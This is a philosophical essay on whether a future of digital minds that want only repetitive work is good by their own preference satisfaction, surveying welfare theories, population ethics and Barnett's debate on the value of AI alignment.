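# Descendants' own satisfaction as a standard for the future, and the adaptive preference objection

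## Is a future good if its inhabitants are satisfied with it?

Anyone who evaluates the far future has to decide whose standards to use. We could apply our own, or we could defer to the future's inhabitants by using the preference-satisfaction standard, under which a future is good to the extent that its inhabitants get what they themselves want. This standard is attractive because distant descendants may differ from us at least as much as we differ from hunter-gatherers, and it would be odd to rate their lives lower merely because those lives would not suit us.

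The standard looks less attractive when the inhabitants want very little. Suppose our descendants are conscious, do repetitive work without end, want to do it and want nothing else. These contented workers have no complaint about their lives, yet a person today who looked at their world would probably feel that it had lost almost everything worth having. That feeling may be only a prejudice in favour of our own tastes, or the workers' contentment may not be enough to make their future good. The dispute draws on the theory of welfare, which concerns how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and on population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist at all. It also raises an older worry about people who come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

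### How selection could change what agents want

The case grew out of worries about selection, the process by which some kinds of agent become more common because they copy themselves, survive or gain resources better than others, whether or not anyone intends it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that humans currently escape much of this pressure. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, but most men don't want this. Human reproduction is also slow, because a couple can produce only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature.

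Both brakes could fail if minds ran on computers. Bostrom's main example is uploading, a hypothetical technique in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it as software. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be mature from the start. Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days or less. This speed would let a rare trait spread much sooner. If one agent in a million had a trait that let its kind grow 1% more per generation than everyone else, that kind would make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. That would take almost 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but between 11 and 12 years with generations of three days.

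Unchecked copying of agents would bring back scarcity. Bostrom notes that the population would grow exponentially, while even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Average income would fall towards subsistence, where an agent who spends anything on a hobby has less left for making copies.

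In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers digital minds that can easily copy themselves and are modified to suit their tasks. Competition might give them better focus, greater commitment, and "more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming". He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He cites farming as a historical precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but farmland fed more people, and larger populations tended to win fights over land.

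Our taste for love, jokes, art and games was adaptive in the past, but Bostrom argues that this gives us no reason to be confident it will remain so. An optimist can reply that such "useless" behaviour is widespread in nature because it is a hard-to-fake signal of fitness, like the peacock's tail, and that future agents will need signals too. Bostrom grants that this is hard to rule out but doubts it for several reasons. Much natural display serves sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce asexually. Advanced agents could also hire auditors to inspect one another directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements more than at expensive watches. And a hard-to-fake signal need not be worth anything in itself (his examples include fashion and gang violence).

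Others have tried to predict what selection would replace those tastes with. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a mailing-list post, the economist Robin Hanson cited a model by Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which asexual reproduction favours very patient, risk-averse investors. A paper by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart suggested that sexual reproduction favours less patience, with the weight on the future halving each generation on average. Hanson expected the longer horizon to win out.

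Hanson (2021) later made a more sweeping prediction in *On Evolved Values*, arguing that with enough further evolution our descendants will probably "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". Humans now have a jumble of desires that happened to lead to offspring in past environments. Hanson argued that an agent facing many changing environments would do better to value descendants directly and work out how to have them in each environment. He thought strong government would not change this, because descendants would learn to please whoever controls reproduction in order to have more descendants. He has since partly changed his mind. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose declared values serve to make a good impression and show which allies one supports. The values that descendants consciously profess may therefore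 stay closer to ours than he had thought.

### Bostrom's two scenarios and the contented workers

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep both consciousness and an interest in pursuits such as play, friendship and art. He describes two ways they might lose.

In the scenario Bostrom calls the mindless outsourcers, uploads begin to buy in mental functions such as arithmetic, because specialised modules perform them more cheaply. The same reasoning extends to language, and eventually to decisions about one's own life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose ground to more efficient competitors. The process could end in an economy of intricate, highly intelligent structures in which no one is conscious. Bostrom describes this as, in a sense, an uninhabited society, rich in technology but with nobody there to benefit.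 The preference-satisfaction standard can hardly be applied to such a world, which has no inhabitants to be satisfied or dissatisfied.

In the other scenario, all-work-and-no-fun, non-stop drudgery might turn out to maximise fitness, with work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers would still be conscious, but Bostrom writes that their world would be radically impoverished in the qualities that give value to life.

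That judgement rests on present-day values, and Hanson has urged people not to rush such judgements. A passage of his in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, compares people who recoil from forecasts of the future with parents tempted to disown a child. He notes that foragers criticised farmers and that farmers criticised industrial society. He advises critics to consider a new era from its typical residents' point of view before rejecting it, but allows that someone who still rejects it after doing so may be right.

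Bostrom does not say that the workers in all-work-and-no-fun are content, and he has given reasons not to assume it. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he observes that the owners of digital workers could adjust the workers' moods directly, and so would choose whichever mood was most productive. That might be joyful eagerness, in which case life could be "quite paradisiacal". But sullen or anxious fixation might be more productive, and he compares a bad version of that life to running on a steep treadmill for 49 years with death as the next break. He does not claim to know which mood would be most productive.

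Hanson's prediction does not imply that our descendants will be content either. Agents who want more descendants than their rivals cannot all get what they want, so a world full of them would contain plenty of frustration. Selection spreads a desire because of what the desire leads agents to do, whether or not they end up satisfied.

The workers' contentment is a stipulation that goes beyond Bostrom's scenario. It is there to isolate the question of whether satisfaction is enough to make a future good. If the workers were miserable, almost every moral theory would count their world as bad, and the question would not arise.

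That question doesn't depend on how likely such a world is. Bostrom claims only that nothing rules his scenarios out. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, thinks unconstrained competition could be really bad, but he also sees ways it might be less bleak. Consciousness might come with any mind that models itself and the world. The values that direct labour also don't have to be the workers' own, so tireless workers might earn resources that somebody else spends on beauty and leisure.

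### Replacement and modification

A population can come to want only work by two different routes.

Replacement happens when new individuals with other values take the place of the old ones. Suppose a few people who are happy to give up leisure upload themselves and make millions of copies, while others keep their hobbies. Eventually nearly everyone alive wants only to work, although nobody has changed their mind. Bostrom adds that the hobbyists need not die out for this to happen. They might run out of resources and disappear, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

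Modification happens when individuals go on existing but their values change. For example, an upload who loves music might edit out that love to stay employable. Bostrom briefly mentions this possibility when he says that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by losing their eudaemonic inclinations. He also mentions suppressing those inclinations, but an upload who still longs for music and never allows herself any has a frustrated desire, so she is not contented.

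Both routes can lead to the same final population, so someone who looks only at what the inhabitants now want will judge the two outcomes alike. But the histories differ in who could complain. The upload who gave up music once wanted something for her own life that she no longer gets, whereas the copies never wanted anything but work and would not have existed if the hobbyists had prevailed. Actual history tends to mix the two routes. Assadi notes that foragers under pressure from farmers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves.

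### What theories of welfare imply about the workers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to things like money that are good only as a means. Derek Parfit sorted accounts of well-being into three families in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes his scheme as now standard but argues for a broader one, and some views combine elements from more than one family. Parfit's version is enough for a first look at the contented workers.

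Hedonists hold that what is best for someone is what would make their life happiest, so the satisfaction they care about is the feeling of contentment. On this view, if the workers feel joyful eagerness all day, their lives go very well, possibly better than any human life so far, and repetition is a drawback only if it bores them. But a being can want to work, and get to work, without feeling anything pleasant. Bostrom speculates that later artificial minds might act on an explicit representation of their goals and have nothing that corresponds to pleasure or pain. A hedonist would find nothing good in the lives of such workers, even if they got everything they wanted.

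Desire theorists hold that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants is actually the case, whether or not this makes them feel good. The contented workers do extremely well by this measure because they have the one thing they want, while most people today get only some of the many things they want. Counting desires across a whole life complicates the case of modification, because the upload who once loved music had desires that went unfulfilled. This complication doesn't arise for workers who came about by replacement, since they had no earlier desires.

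Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better whether or not anyone wants them. On this view, the contented workers' lives are poor in these respects because they have no friends and no curiosity, even though they do not mind. If the list also includes pleasure, an enjoyable working life is good in that respect. Objective-list theorists still have to explain how something can be good for a being that would not consider itself any better off for having it.

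### Good for the worker, good for the world, right to bring about

A theory of welfare is only about whether the workers' lives are good for the workers themselves. People who call the workers' future terrible may instead mean that such lives don't make the world better, or that it was wrong to create them.

Whether the world is better depends partly on how welfare relates to value in general. Welfarism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, holds that well-being is the only value. Even welfarists need a further premise to get from "this life is good for the worker" to "it is better that the worker exists". The answer also depends on the alternative. A galaxy of contented workers might be better than an empty galaxy but far worse than one full of eudaemonic agents. Bostrom's complaint is largely comparative. He thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if every eudaemonic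 agent survived, because their competitors would consume space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to more meaningful purposes.

The greater fitness of a future's inhabitants does not make that future good. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed all mammals, the pathogen would have proven fitter, but the outcome would still not be good.

A future can be bad without anyone having done wrong, because wrongdoing requires someone who acts. An owner who designs minds to want nothing but profitable work has made a choice, and he may have exploited or wronged someone by making it, even if every one of those minds enjoys its life. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote to *Superintelligence*, where he says that an outcome with constantly well-pleased workers might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds, and that moral theories disagree about which grounds. But nobody chose farming for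 humanity, and Assadi declines to call it a mistake for that reason. If a world of contented workers came about in the same way, through many small competitive steps, there might be nobody to blame, however much better the alternatives would have been.

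## Judging a future by its inhabitants' own preferences

### What it takes to satisfy a preference

To judge a future by whether its inhabitants get what they want, we need to know what counts as getting it. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke gives the usual definition, on which a preference for any state of affairs is satisfied if and only if that state of affairs obtains. The person need not feel fulfilled, or even know that she has got what she wanted.

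Satisfaction in this sense differs from felt satisfaction, the experience of contentment. To adapt an example of Zinke's, a being on a distant planet might wish only for the number of fish in the Amazon to be even. If the number is even and one fish dies, she goes from having everything she wants to having nothing she wants, although nothing in her mind has changed and she will never hear about it.

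It is hard to believe that the fish could make her life go better. Parfit made the same point with a man who meets a sick stranger, hopes she recovers and never learns that she did. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, surveys ways to repair the theory. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not be true at a time unless the person existed then. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes a football fan's desire for her team to win, which some fans want as much as anything in their own lives. Another repair counts a fulfilled desire only if the person knows it has come true. The fan's desire then counts, but a husband's secret affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about. Some philosophers reject all these repairs and accept that the stranger's recovery is good for the man who hoped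 for it.

Whether the choice between these versions matters for the contented workers depends on what they want. A worker who wants only to perform her task can hardly be wrong about whether she is performing it, so her life is good on every version. But if she wants what the task is meant to achieve, such as an improvement in the eighth decimal of Bostrom's output measure, her owner could disconnect the production line and keep sending her the same readings. She would feel as content as before, but on the unrestricted definition she would not be getting what she wants. Anyone who still thinks her life is going just as well must value her feelings, or her belief that she has succeeded.

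Desire theorists usually also count only what people want for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a skier wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of a planned trip. She then has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. The contented workers pass this test easily because they want the work itself, unlike a human clerk who may put up with dull work for the wage.

### Would informed workers want something else?

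People often want things only because they are ignorant or confused. Heathwood describes a man who craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The popular response is to replace actual preferences with informed ones. Zinke cites Richard Arneson, who describes informed preferences as those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. If the man knew about his allergy, he would probably stop wanting the pie.

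He changes his mind when he is informed because he has other desires: he doesn't want to be ill, and he may want to go hiking tomorrow. The contented workers have no desires besides working, and they aren't making a mistake that a visitor could correct. A visitor could accurately describe friendship, music and the history of their own kind, and they could understand all of it without finding a reason to stop working.

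John Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Heathwood doubts that full information must remove a desire like this. He suspects that people who insist it would are treating the loss of worthless desires as part of becoming informed. That view would require some things to be worth having whether or not anyone wants them, which desire theorists deny.

Heathwood prefers to leave actual desires as they are. He thinks eating the pie is good in itself for the man who craves it but bad for him overall, because it frustrates so many of his later desires. The contented workers fare even better on this approach, since their work doesn't keep them from anything else they want.

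Some definitions of informed preference require the person to appreciate the facts vividly as well as know them. A vivid sense of what friendship is like might be more likely than knowledge alone to make the workers want it, but a mind with no capacity for attachment might have to be rebuilt before it could have that sense. The philosopher James Griffin raised a related difficulty about caviar, an acquired taste. A fully informed Griffin might want caviar, but giving it to the actual Griffin, who hasn't acquired the taste, doesn't benefit him. Likewise, a rebuilt worker might want friends, but it does not follow that the existing worker would benefit from having them.

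Peter Railton's version avoids this result by asking what a person's fully informed self would want for the actual, uninformed person. An informed Griffin might well tell us to keep the caviar. Similarly, an informed and rebuilt worker could advise us to leave her former self, who enjoys her task and is indifferent to company, alone. She might also despise her former self and wish her ill. Heathwood notes that we could rule this out by stipulating that the adviser wants only what is good for the person advised, but that would define a person's good in terms of itself.

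John Stuart Mill proposed a different test in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He would ask people who know two pleasures which one they prefer, apart from any sense of moral duty. He thought these judges would choose a life that uses the higher faculties even if it brought more discontent, and that a contented fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question. To apply the test here, a judge would have to know both the life of a contented worker and that of one of Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, who still care about play, friendship and art.

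Mill required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both lives. This is reasonable to ask of humans, because someone who learns to love poetry can usually still enjoy a game of cards. It may be impossible when the two lives suit differently built minds. To show a worker what friendship is like from the inside, an engineer might have to give her affection and loneliness, and perhaps the capacity to be bored. Her old task might then bore her, and her preference for friendship would only show what suits her new mind. The procedure would be just as unreliable in reverse. If the engineer removed a poet's interest in everything except the task, the poet would report that the task was all she wanted.

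Mill's test would carry more weight if the workers had a dormant capacity for friendship and, after trying friendship, chose it over work. But such workers would be closer to people who have never had the chance to make friends, and the hard case is a mind that has no capacity for friendship.

### Why a being's good might depend on what it wants

One argument for deferring to the workers' preferences comes from Railton. He held that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Heathwood agrees, and finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone with things that leave her "utterly unimpressed" and always will. The contented workers would have no use for a concert hall, and a critic who insisted that the concerts were good for them anyway would have to explain in what sense the benefit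 was theirs.

Desire theorists can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods. Nearly everyone wants them, so nearly everyone benefits from having them. If someone had no interest in either, Heathwood thinks it is at least as plausible that they would do her no good as that they would.

Railton's principle supports less than the full standard, however. The principle is that nothing can be good for a being unless it could engage that being, which leaves open whether everything that engages a being is good for it. Someone could accept that concerts do nothing for the workers and still deny that endless repetition does them much good. Hybrid theorists, for example, hold that welfare consists in wanting or enjoying things that are worth having. On their view, the workers could gain little from either their work, which is not worth much, or worthwhile things, which do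 not appeal to them. Desire theorists need a further argument to show that if something appeals to a being, that is enough to make it good for that being.

### Respecting each person's own judgement

The economist John Harsanyi defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that when we decide what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Its appeal is partly political, because outsiders who claim to know what is good for other people have often been wrong and overbearing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* similarly says that preference views capture individual autonomy better than views based on happiness. If a worker says she wants to go on working, and she understands the alternatives, it seems presumptuous to overrule her.

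But respecting people's preferences is a different aim from having as many satisfied preferences as possible. Zinke points out two ways to satisfy a preference. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Zinke thinks the second method is sometimes right. If Ann dreams of becoming a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. But the extreme version of this method is what Zinke calls the preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If only the total amount of satisfaction mattered, we ought to use the machine on everyone.

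People's wish to keep their present preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can change that wish first. One could adopt a rule of satisfying existing preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't. Zinke thinks this rule fits most people's intuitions, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian, who tries to maximise overall preference satisfaction, can justify it. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, which adds autonomy as a second value.

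Autonomy does not settle whether the workers' future is good either. Respect for a worker's judgement is a reason not to interfere with her once she exists, but it is not obviously a reason to prefer a world full of such workers to a world of people with wider interests, because nobody in the second world overrules any worker's judgement. Harsanyi's principle is strongest as a guide to treating beings who already exist.

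### Impartiality between kinds of mind, and Barnett's argument

A third reason for the standard is that it treats all minds alike. If a human's desire matters, it would be arbitrary to ignore an equally strong desire because the being who has it runs on silicon or wants something we find odd. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett says that a human's desire for a luxury watch does not seem much worthier than an AI's desire to make a paperclip.

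Barnett argues against the belief that total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of welfare, should care a lot about aligning AI with human preferences. His premise is that utilitarians who equate welfare with satisfied preferences count those preferences no matter who has them. He argues that AIs will probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not these match ours. Alignment would therefore change which preferences are satisfied without clearly increasing total satisfaction. Barnett concludes that on utilitarian grounds the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. By "unaligned" he means only that an AI does not share human preferences, and he notes that most employees are unaligned with their employers in the same sense.

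He concedes that if alignment made future minds more likely to be conscious, it could clearly be valuable to utilitarians who care about experience, though he finds the arguments that it would do so weak. He also concedes that alignment is clearly valuable if we give special weight to the survival of the human species, a view he rejects as speciesist, or if we give priority to people alive now or in the near future, a view he finds compelling.

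In a 2018 passage that Barnett quotes, Paul Christiano thought that people feel warmly towards AI descendants because they picture them as children. He suggested that it would be just as accurate to picture corporations, with an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett replied that even a being with such an arbitrary goal could be conscious and enjoy achieving it. He also expected AIs trained largely on human data to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. On his view, the contented workers' narrow wants would be no reason to discount them.

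The most detailed objections came from two commenters under the post, Ryan and Rohin. Ryan argued against Barnett's focus on beings who satisfy ordinary wants in the course of economic life. He thought that beings deliberately created to have very good lives could contain far more value for the same computing power. What matters most would then be whether those in control want to create such lives. He guessed that, by his own values, the future would have about 1/5 to 1/20 of its possible value if other humans controlled it, and about 1/20 to 1/100 if unaligned AIs did. He also wrote in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that he didn't understand any version of preference utilitarianism that matched what Barnett was describing.

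Barnett answered that satisfaction counts just as much when a selfish being produces it for itself. He thought Ryan had not shown why humans would devote more resources than AIs to creating good lives. Ryan presented his numbers as guesses, and they depended on his expectation that thoughtful humans would converge on roughly his own values after long reflection. Barnett doubted that reflection would lead people to the same values.

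Rohin used a toy model to argue that anyone with particular values should want to preserve the chance that those values shape the future. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity would give your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an unaligned AI with randomly drawn values would give them an expected weight of one in a million. Barnett replied that new generations of humans also bring new values, so by this reasoning one should perhaps worry about generational change almost as much as about unaligned AIs. Rohin accepted that such change could be bad but expected future humans to resemble him more than unaligned AIs would.

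Barnett and Rohin disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Rohin agreed that alignment work might be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian perspective, and thought it might even be harmful. Barnett put the chance that it is harmful on that view at more than 30%. Rohin mainly objected to Barnett using such a modest claim to cast doubt on slowing AI down.

Another commenter objected that AIs might spend far more time producing things than consuming them, and that fear or stress might be useful while they work. This problem bears more directly on the contented workers. Barnett's argument depends on AIs getting what they want, but having preferences doesn't guarantee that they will.

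Treating minds impartially also doesn't require adopting the preference-satisfaction standard. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls the attempt to privilege human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. That may be right if people favour human values only because humans hold them. But a critic who thinks friendship is good for any being capable of it, human or AI, is also impartial between kinds of mind. She can give the workers' interests the same weight as anyone else's while disagreeing with them about what those interests are.

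### How Hanson rated a future of emulations

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of ems, his word for brain emulations. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked him to rate several futures from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson, who took 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best, gave 2 to a future in which humans never build any form of AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the era of ems. He would lower the 5 only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year into that era.

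Caplan was appalled, and wrote in a follow-up post on Econlib (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. Hanson replied that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount. He also accused Caplan of reserving consciousness and moral value for creatures made of many oxygen atoms.

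Hanson said his 5 scored the value of the entire future, and he gave it partly because a civilisation that reaches the em stage has a decent chance of continuing further. He never said how much of the score came from the ems' own lives, or whether he was measuring those lives by satisfied preferences, happiness or something else, so we can't treat the 5 as a verdict under the preference-satisfaction standard. He also insisted that he wrote the book as an expert on facts and that his values should not affect how people judged it.

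In the book's chapter *Choices*, Hanson writes that any evaluation of the em era depends on the criteria we use. He describes a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues of how people judge possible societies in 2050. The respondents cared most about whether future people would be warm, honest and caring, and little about pleasure, wealth or freedom. The contented workers would probably do badly by that measure because they care about nobody, though they might never harm anyone.

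Hanson's rating also concerns a different population. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the idea is to port the software in a specific human brain to new hardware, so an em starts out with that person's desires. Caplan imagined something closer to the contented workers. He predicted that people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson replied that most of his forecasts would hold however robot-like the typical em was, at least within the usual human range. His reply defends his forecasts but leaves open what he would think of workers outside that range.

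### Preferences without consciousness

Caplan also complained in another Econlib post (2016) that Hanson claimed to avoid the philosophy of mind but tacitly assumed that ems are as human as we are. This assumption matters a great deal if we judge a future by its inhabitants' preferences. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers leave behind an economy of intelligent structures in which nobody is conscious. That world has inhabitants in the relevant sense only if something without consciousness can have preferences that count.

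Barnett thinks that under preference utilitarianism it shouldn't matter much whether an agent is conscious. The definition of satisfaction seems to support him. If a preference can be satisfied without anyone feeling or knowing it, a system that reliably pursues a goal might count as having preferences, and its success would add value. The outsourcers' economy could then be an excellent future, even better than a world of eudaemonic agents, who want many things and often fail to get them. An automated PepsiCo that met its profit targets would also be doing well, though it is hard to see whom this would benefit.

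Most people would rather deny that such goals count. One way is to use Heathwood's distinction between two senses of desire. In the thin sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it. In the richer sense, the thing has to appeal to the one who wants it. The psychologist Kent Berridge found a similar split in addiction, where people can want a drug without liking it. If only the richer kind of desire counts, and nothing can appeal to a system that has no experience, then the outsourcers' world contains no welfare, good or bad. Beings that can't speak would still count, because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, a mouse's pain matters to the mouse even though it can't say so.

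If a desire's fulfilment can count without anyone experiencing it, this position needs to explain why the desire must belong to a conscious being. Railton's principle that what is good for a being must be capable of engaging it suggests an answer. The being must have a point of view from which the thing looks attractive, even if it never learns that the thing has come about. A defender of the standard who accepts this answer can regard the outsourcers' world as worthless and still approve of the contented workers' world, because the work appeals to the workers.

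## Whether creating satisfied preferences adds value

Selection would give the contented workers their desire to work and would also produce the economy that supplies that work. Anyone who judges a future by its satisfied preferences therefore needs a rule for preferences that arise together with the things that satisfy them.

### Parfit's addict

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tested such rules on a single life. He imagines offering to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful. Otherwise, your days will go on as they do now.

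Parfit calls theories "Summative" if they give every fulfilled desire a positive number and every unfulfilled one a negative number, according to its strength, and then add up the numbers. Such a theory implies that the injection that addicts you makes you better off. You would dislike being an addict, but perhaps only mildly, since the main nuisance is having to carry supplies of the drug. Thousands of intense cravings, each promptly met, easily outweigh that dislike.

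Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. He would count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or part of a life considered as a whole. You would rather not become addicted, and once addicted you would rather be cured. You already took the morning cravings into account when you formed those preferences, so he doesn't need to count them again.

Less drastic repairs also have problems. We could ignore any desire that its owner would prefer not to have, but Parfit points out that someone in agony badly wants it to end and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repair would imply that agony can't be bad for her. Heathwood adds that if people benefit only from desires they want to have, then animals, and people who never reflect on their desires, can't benefit from anything. He suggests that a Summative theory might instead count only desires in his richer sense, since the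 drug doesn't seem to appeal to Parfit's addict at all.

The contented workers pass all of these tests. They don't wish to be rid of their desire to work, and the work appeals to them. If we asked them about their lives as a whole, they would choose the lives they have. Parfit's example depends largely on the addict's regret, and the workers have no regrets.

### Preferring the life one has

Global preferences settle the addict's case because he would prefer the same life whichever one he led. Parfit also discusses a choice where his preference would depend on which option he took. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice. If we consult only the preferences he has in the option he takes, each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit avoids this by comparing the strength of the preferences he would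 have in both options. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading gives him the better evening.

The workers' case is similar. Suppose an engineer could build a certain mind either as a contented worker or as one of Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, and she would be glad of whichever life she got. Comparing the strength of her attachment to each life might well favour the worker's, since a being with many interests is often torn between them. But the engineer also decides how attached the worker is to her life, so he could make it the better one by this measure just by strengthening that attachment. Selection could have the same effect if fervent workers were more productive. It is also doubtful that the worker and the agent would be the same individual, and if they would not, neither life is better than the other for anyone.

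Some workers might have no opinion about their lives as a whole. Heathwood mentions the option of asking which whole life such beings would want if they had global desires. For a worker who thinks only about the next task, this raises the same problem as Mill's judges, because her answer would depend on what else the engineer changed to let her consider her life as a whole.

Another limit of global preferences is that each covers only one person's life. Parfit compares fifty superb years, full of love and achievement, with an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. On a Summative theory, the second life is better if it lasts long enough. Parfit rejects this, and expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he led. However, the lives of millions of people do not form a single life about which anyone could have such a preference. Even if we use global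 preferences to assess each worker, we still have to decide how a huge number of satisfied workers compares with a smaller number of other people, or with nobody at all.

### Two invented futures

An invented example shows how much depends on that decision. The varied future contains 1 million people, each with 10 equally strong preferences, 7 satisfied and 3 frustrated. The worker future contains 10 million contented workers, each with 2 preferences of that same strength (say, to do the task and to do it well), both satisfied.

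| Way of counting | Varied future | Worker future | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied +1, frustrated −1, total | 4 million | 20 million | 0 |
| Satisfied +1, frustrated −1, average per life | 4 | 2 | undefined |
| The same average, with each life's preferences scaled to a total weight of 1 | 0.4 | 1 | undefined |
| Satisfied 0, frustrated −1, total | −3 million | 0 | 0 |

Each varied life scores 7 − 3 = 4 and each worker's life scores 2, so the workers' future has the higher total only because it has so many more people. The totals would be equal if there were 2 million workers, or if there were still 10 million but each preference in the varied future were five times as strong.

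Only the plain average puts the varied future ahead, and that result depends on how we count preferences. If each worker had 5 satisfied preferences instead of 2, the workers would lead by 5 to 4. It isn't obvious which count is right, since a desire to work all week could be one desire or seven. Scaling each life to the same weight avoids that problem, and it also suits people who doubt that we can compare the strength of desires in very different minds. But scaling gives the top score to any being that wants a single thing and gets it, however small that thing is.

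### Adding up satisfaction

Total preference utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total preference satisfaction minus total frustration. On this view, a new being's satisfied preference is worth as much as an additional satisfied preference in someone who already exists. Barnett's doubts about the value of alignment depend on this way of counting.

The main objection to the view that creating satisfied preferences adds value is that it implies enough extra lives can make up for any loss of quality. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes how difficult it has been to avoid this conclusion without implying something equally hard to believe.

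However, the worker future is not a straightforward instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, because the workers get everything they want. By the scaled measure their lives could not go better, so someone who thinks those lives are barely worth living has to explain why having few wants makes a life poor. A desire theorist can do so only by counting the number of satisfied desires, and Parfit's addict example shows how easily an engineer could inflate that number.

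Averaging avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has implications that most philosophers find worse. It implies that any number of people with very good lives would be a worse population than a single person whose life is slightly better. It also implies that a world containing one person in constant torture would be worse than a world containing millions of people whose torment is only slightly milder.

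A critical-level principle subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding. With a critical level of 3, the varied future in the example scores 1 million and the worker future scores −10 million. The varied future scores higher at any critical level above about 1.8. But on this version of the principle, adding a worker who gets everything she wants makes the world worse because she didn't want more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critical levels also lead to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding tormented lives is sometimes better than adding some number of lives worth living.

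### Counting only frustration

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argued that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good. He called this view antifrustrationism and wrote that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

He asks us to imagine painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. She now has an extra satisfied preference, but it is hard to see how we have benefited her. Selection would do something similar on an enormous scale if it filled the world with beings who want to work and have work to do.

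Antifrustrationism therefore makes the worker future exactly as good as an empty world, which fits the suspicion that the workers' contentment adds little value. But it doesn't support ranking the varied future higher. The varied future's 3 million frustrated preferences put it below both the worker future and the empty world, and its 7 million satisfied preferences don't offset them.

The main objection to antifrustrationism is that it implies a woman who loves her life, but dies without reading one book she wanted to read, made the world worse by existing, at least if we consider only her own preferences. An antifrustrationist can reply that people who already exist want to go on living, and that many of them want children and successors, so emptying the world would frustrate many preferences. That is a good reason not to empty an inhabited world, but it doesn't explain why a world in which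 nobody had ever lived would be better than one full of people whose lives went almost entirely as they wished.

Peter Singer defended a similar position. On his debit model, creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference merely cancels it. The final balances in the example are the same as Fehige's, but the model makes the risk in the worker future clearer. Whoever creates 10 million workers takes on 20 million debits and must keep providing work to cancel them. If the work ran out and all those preferences went unmet, the balance would fall from 0 to −20 million, far below that of the varied future.

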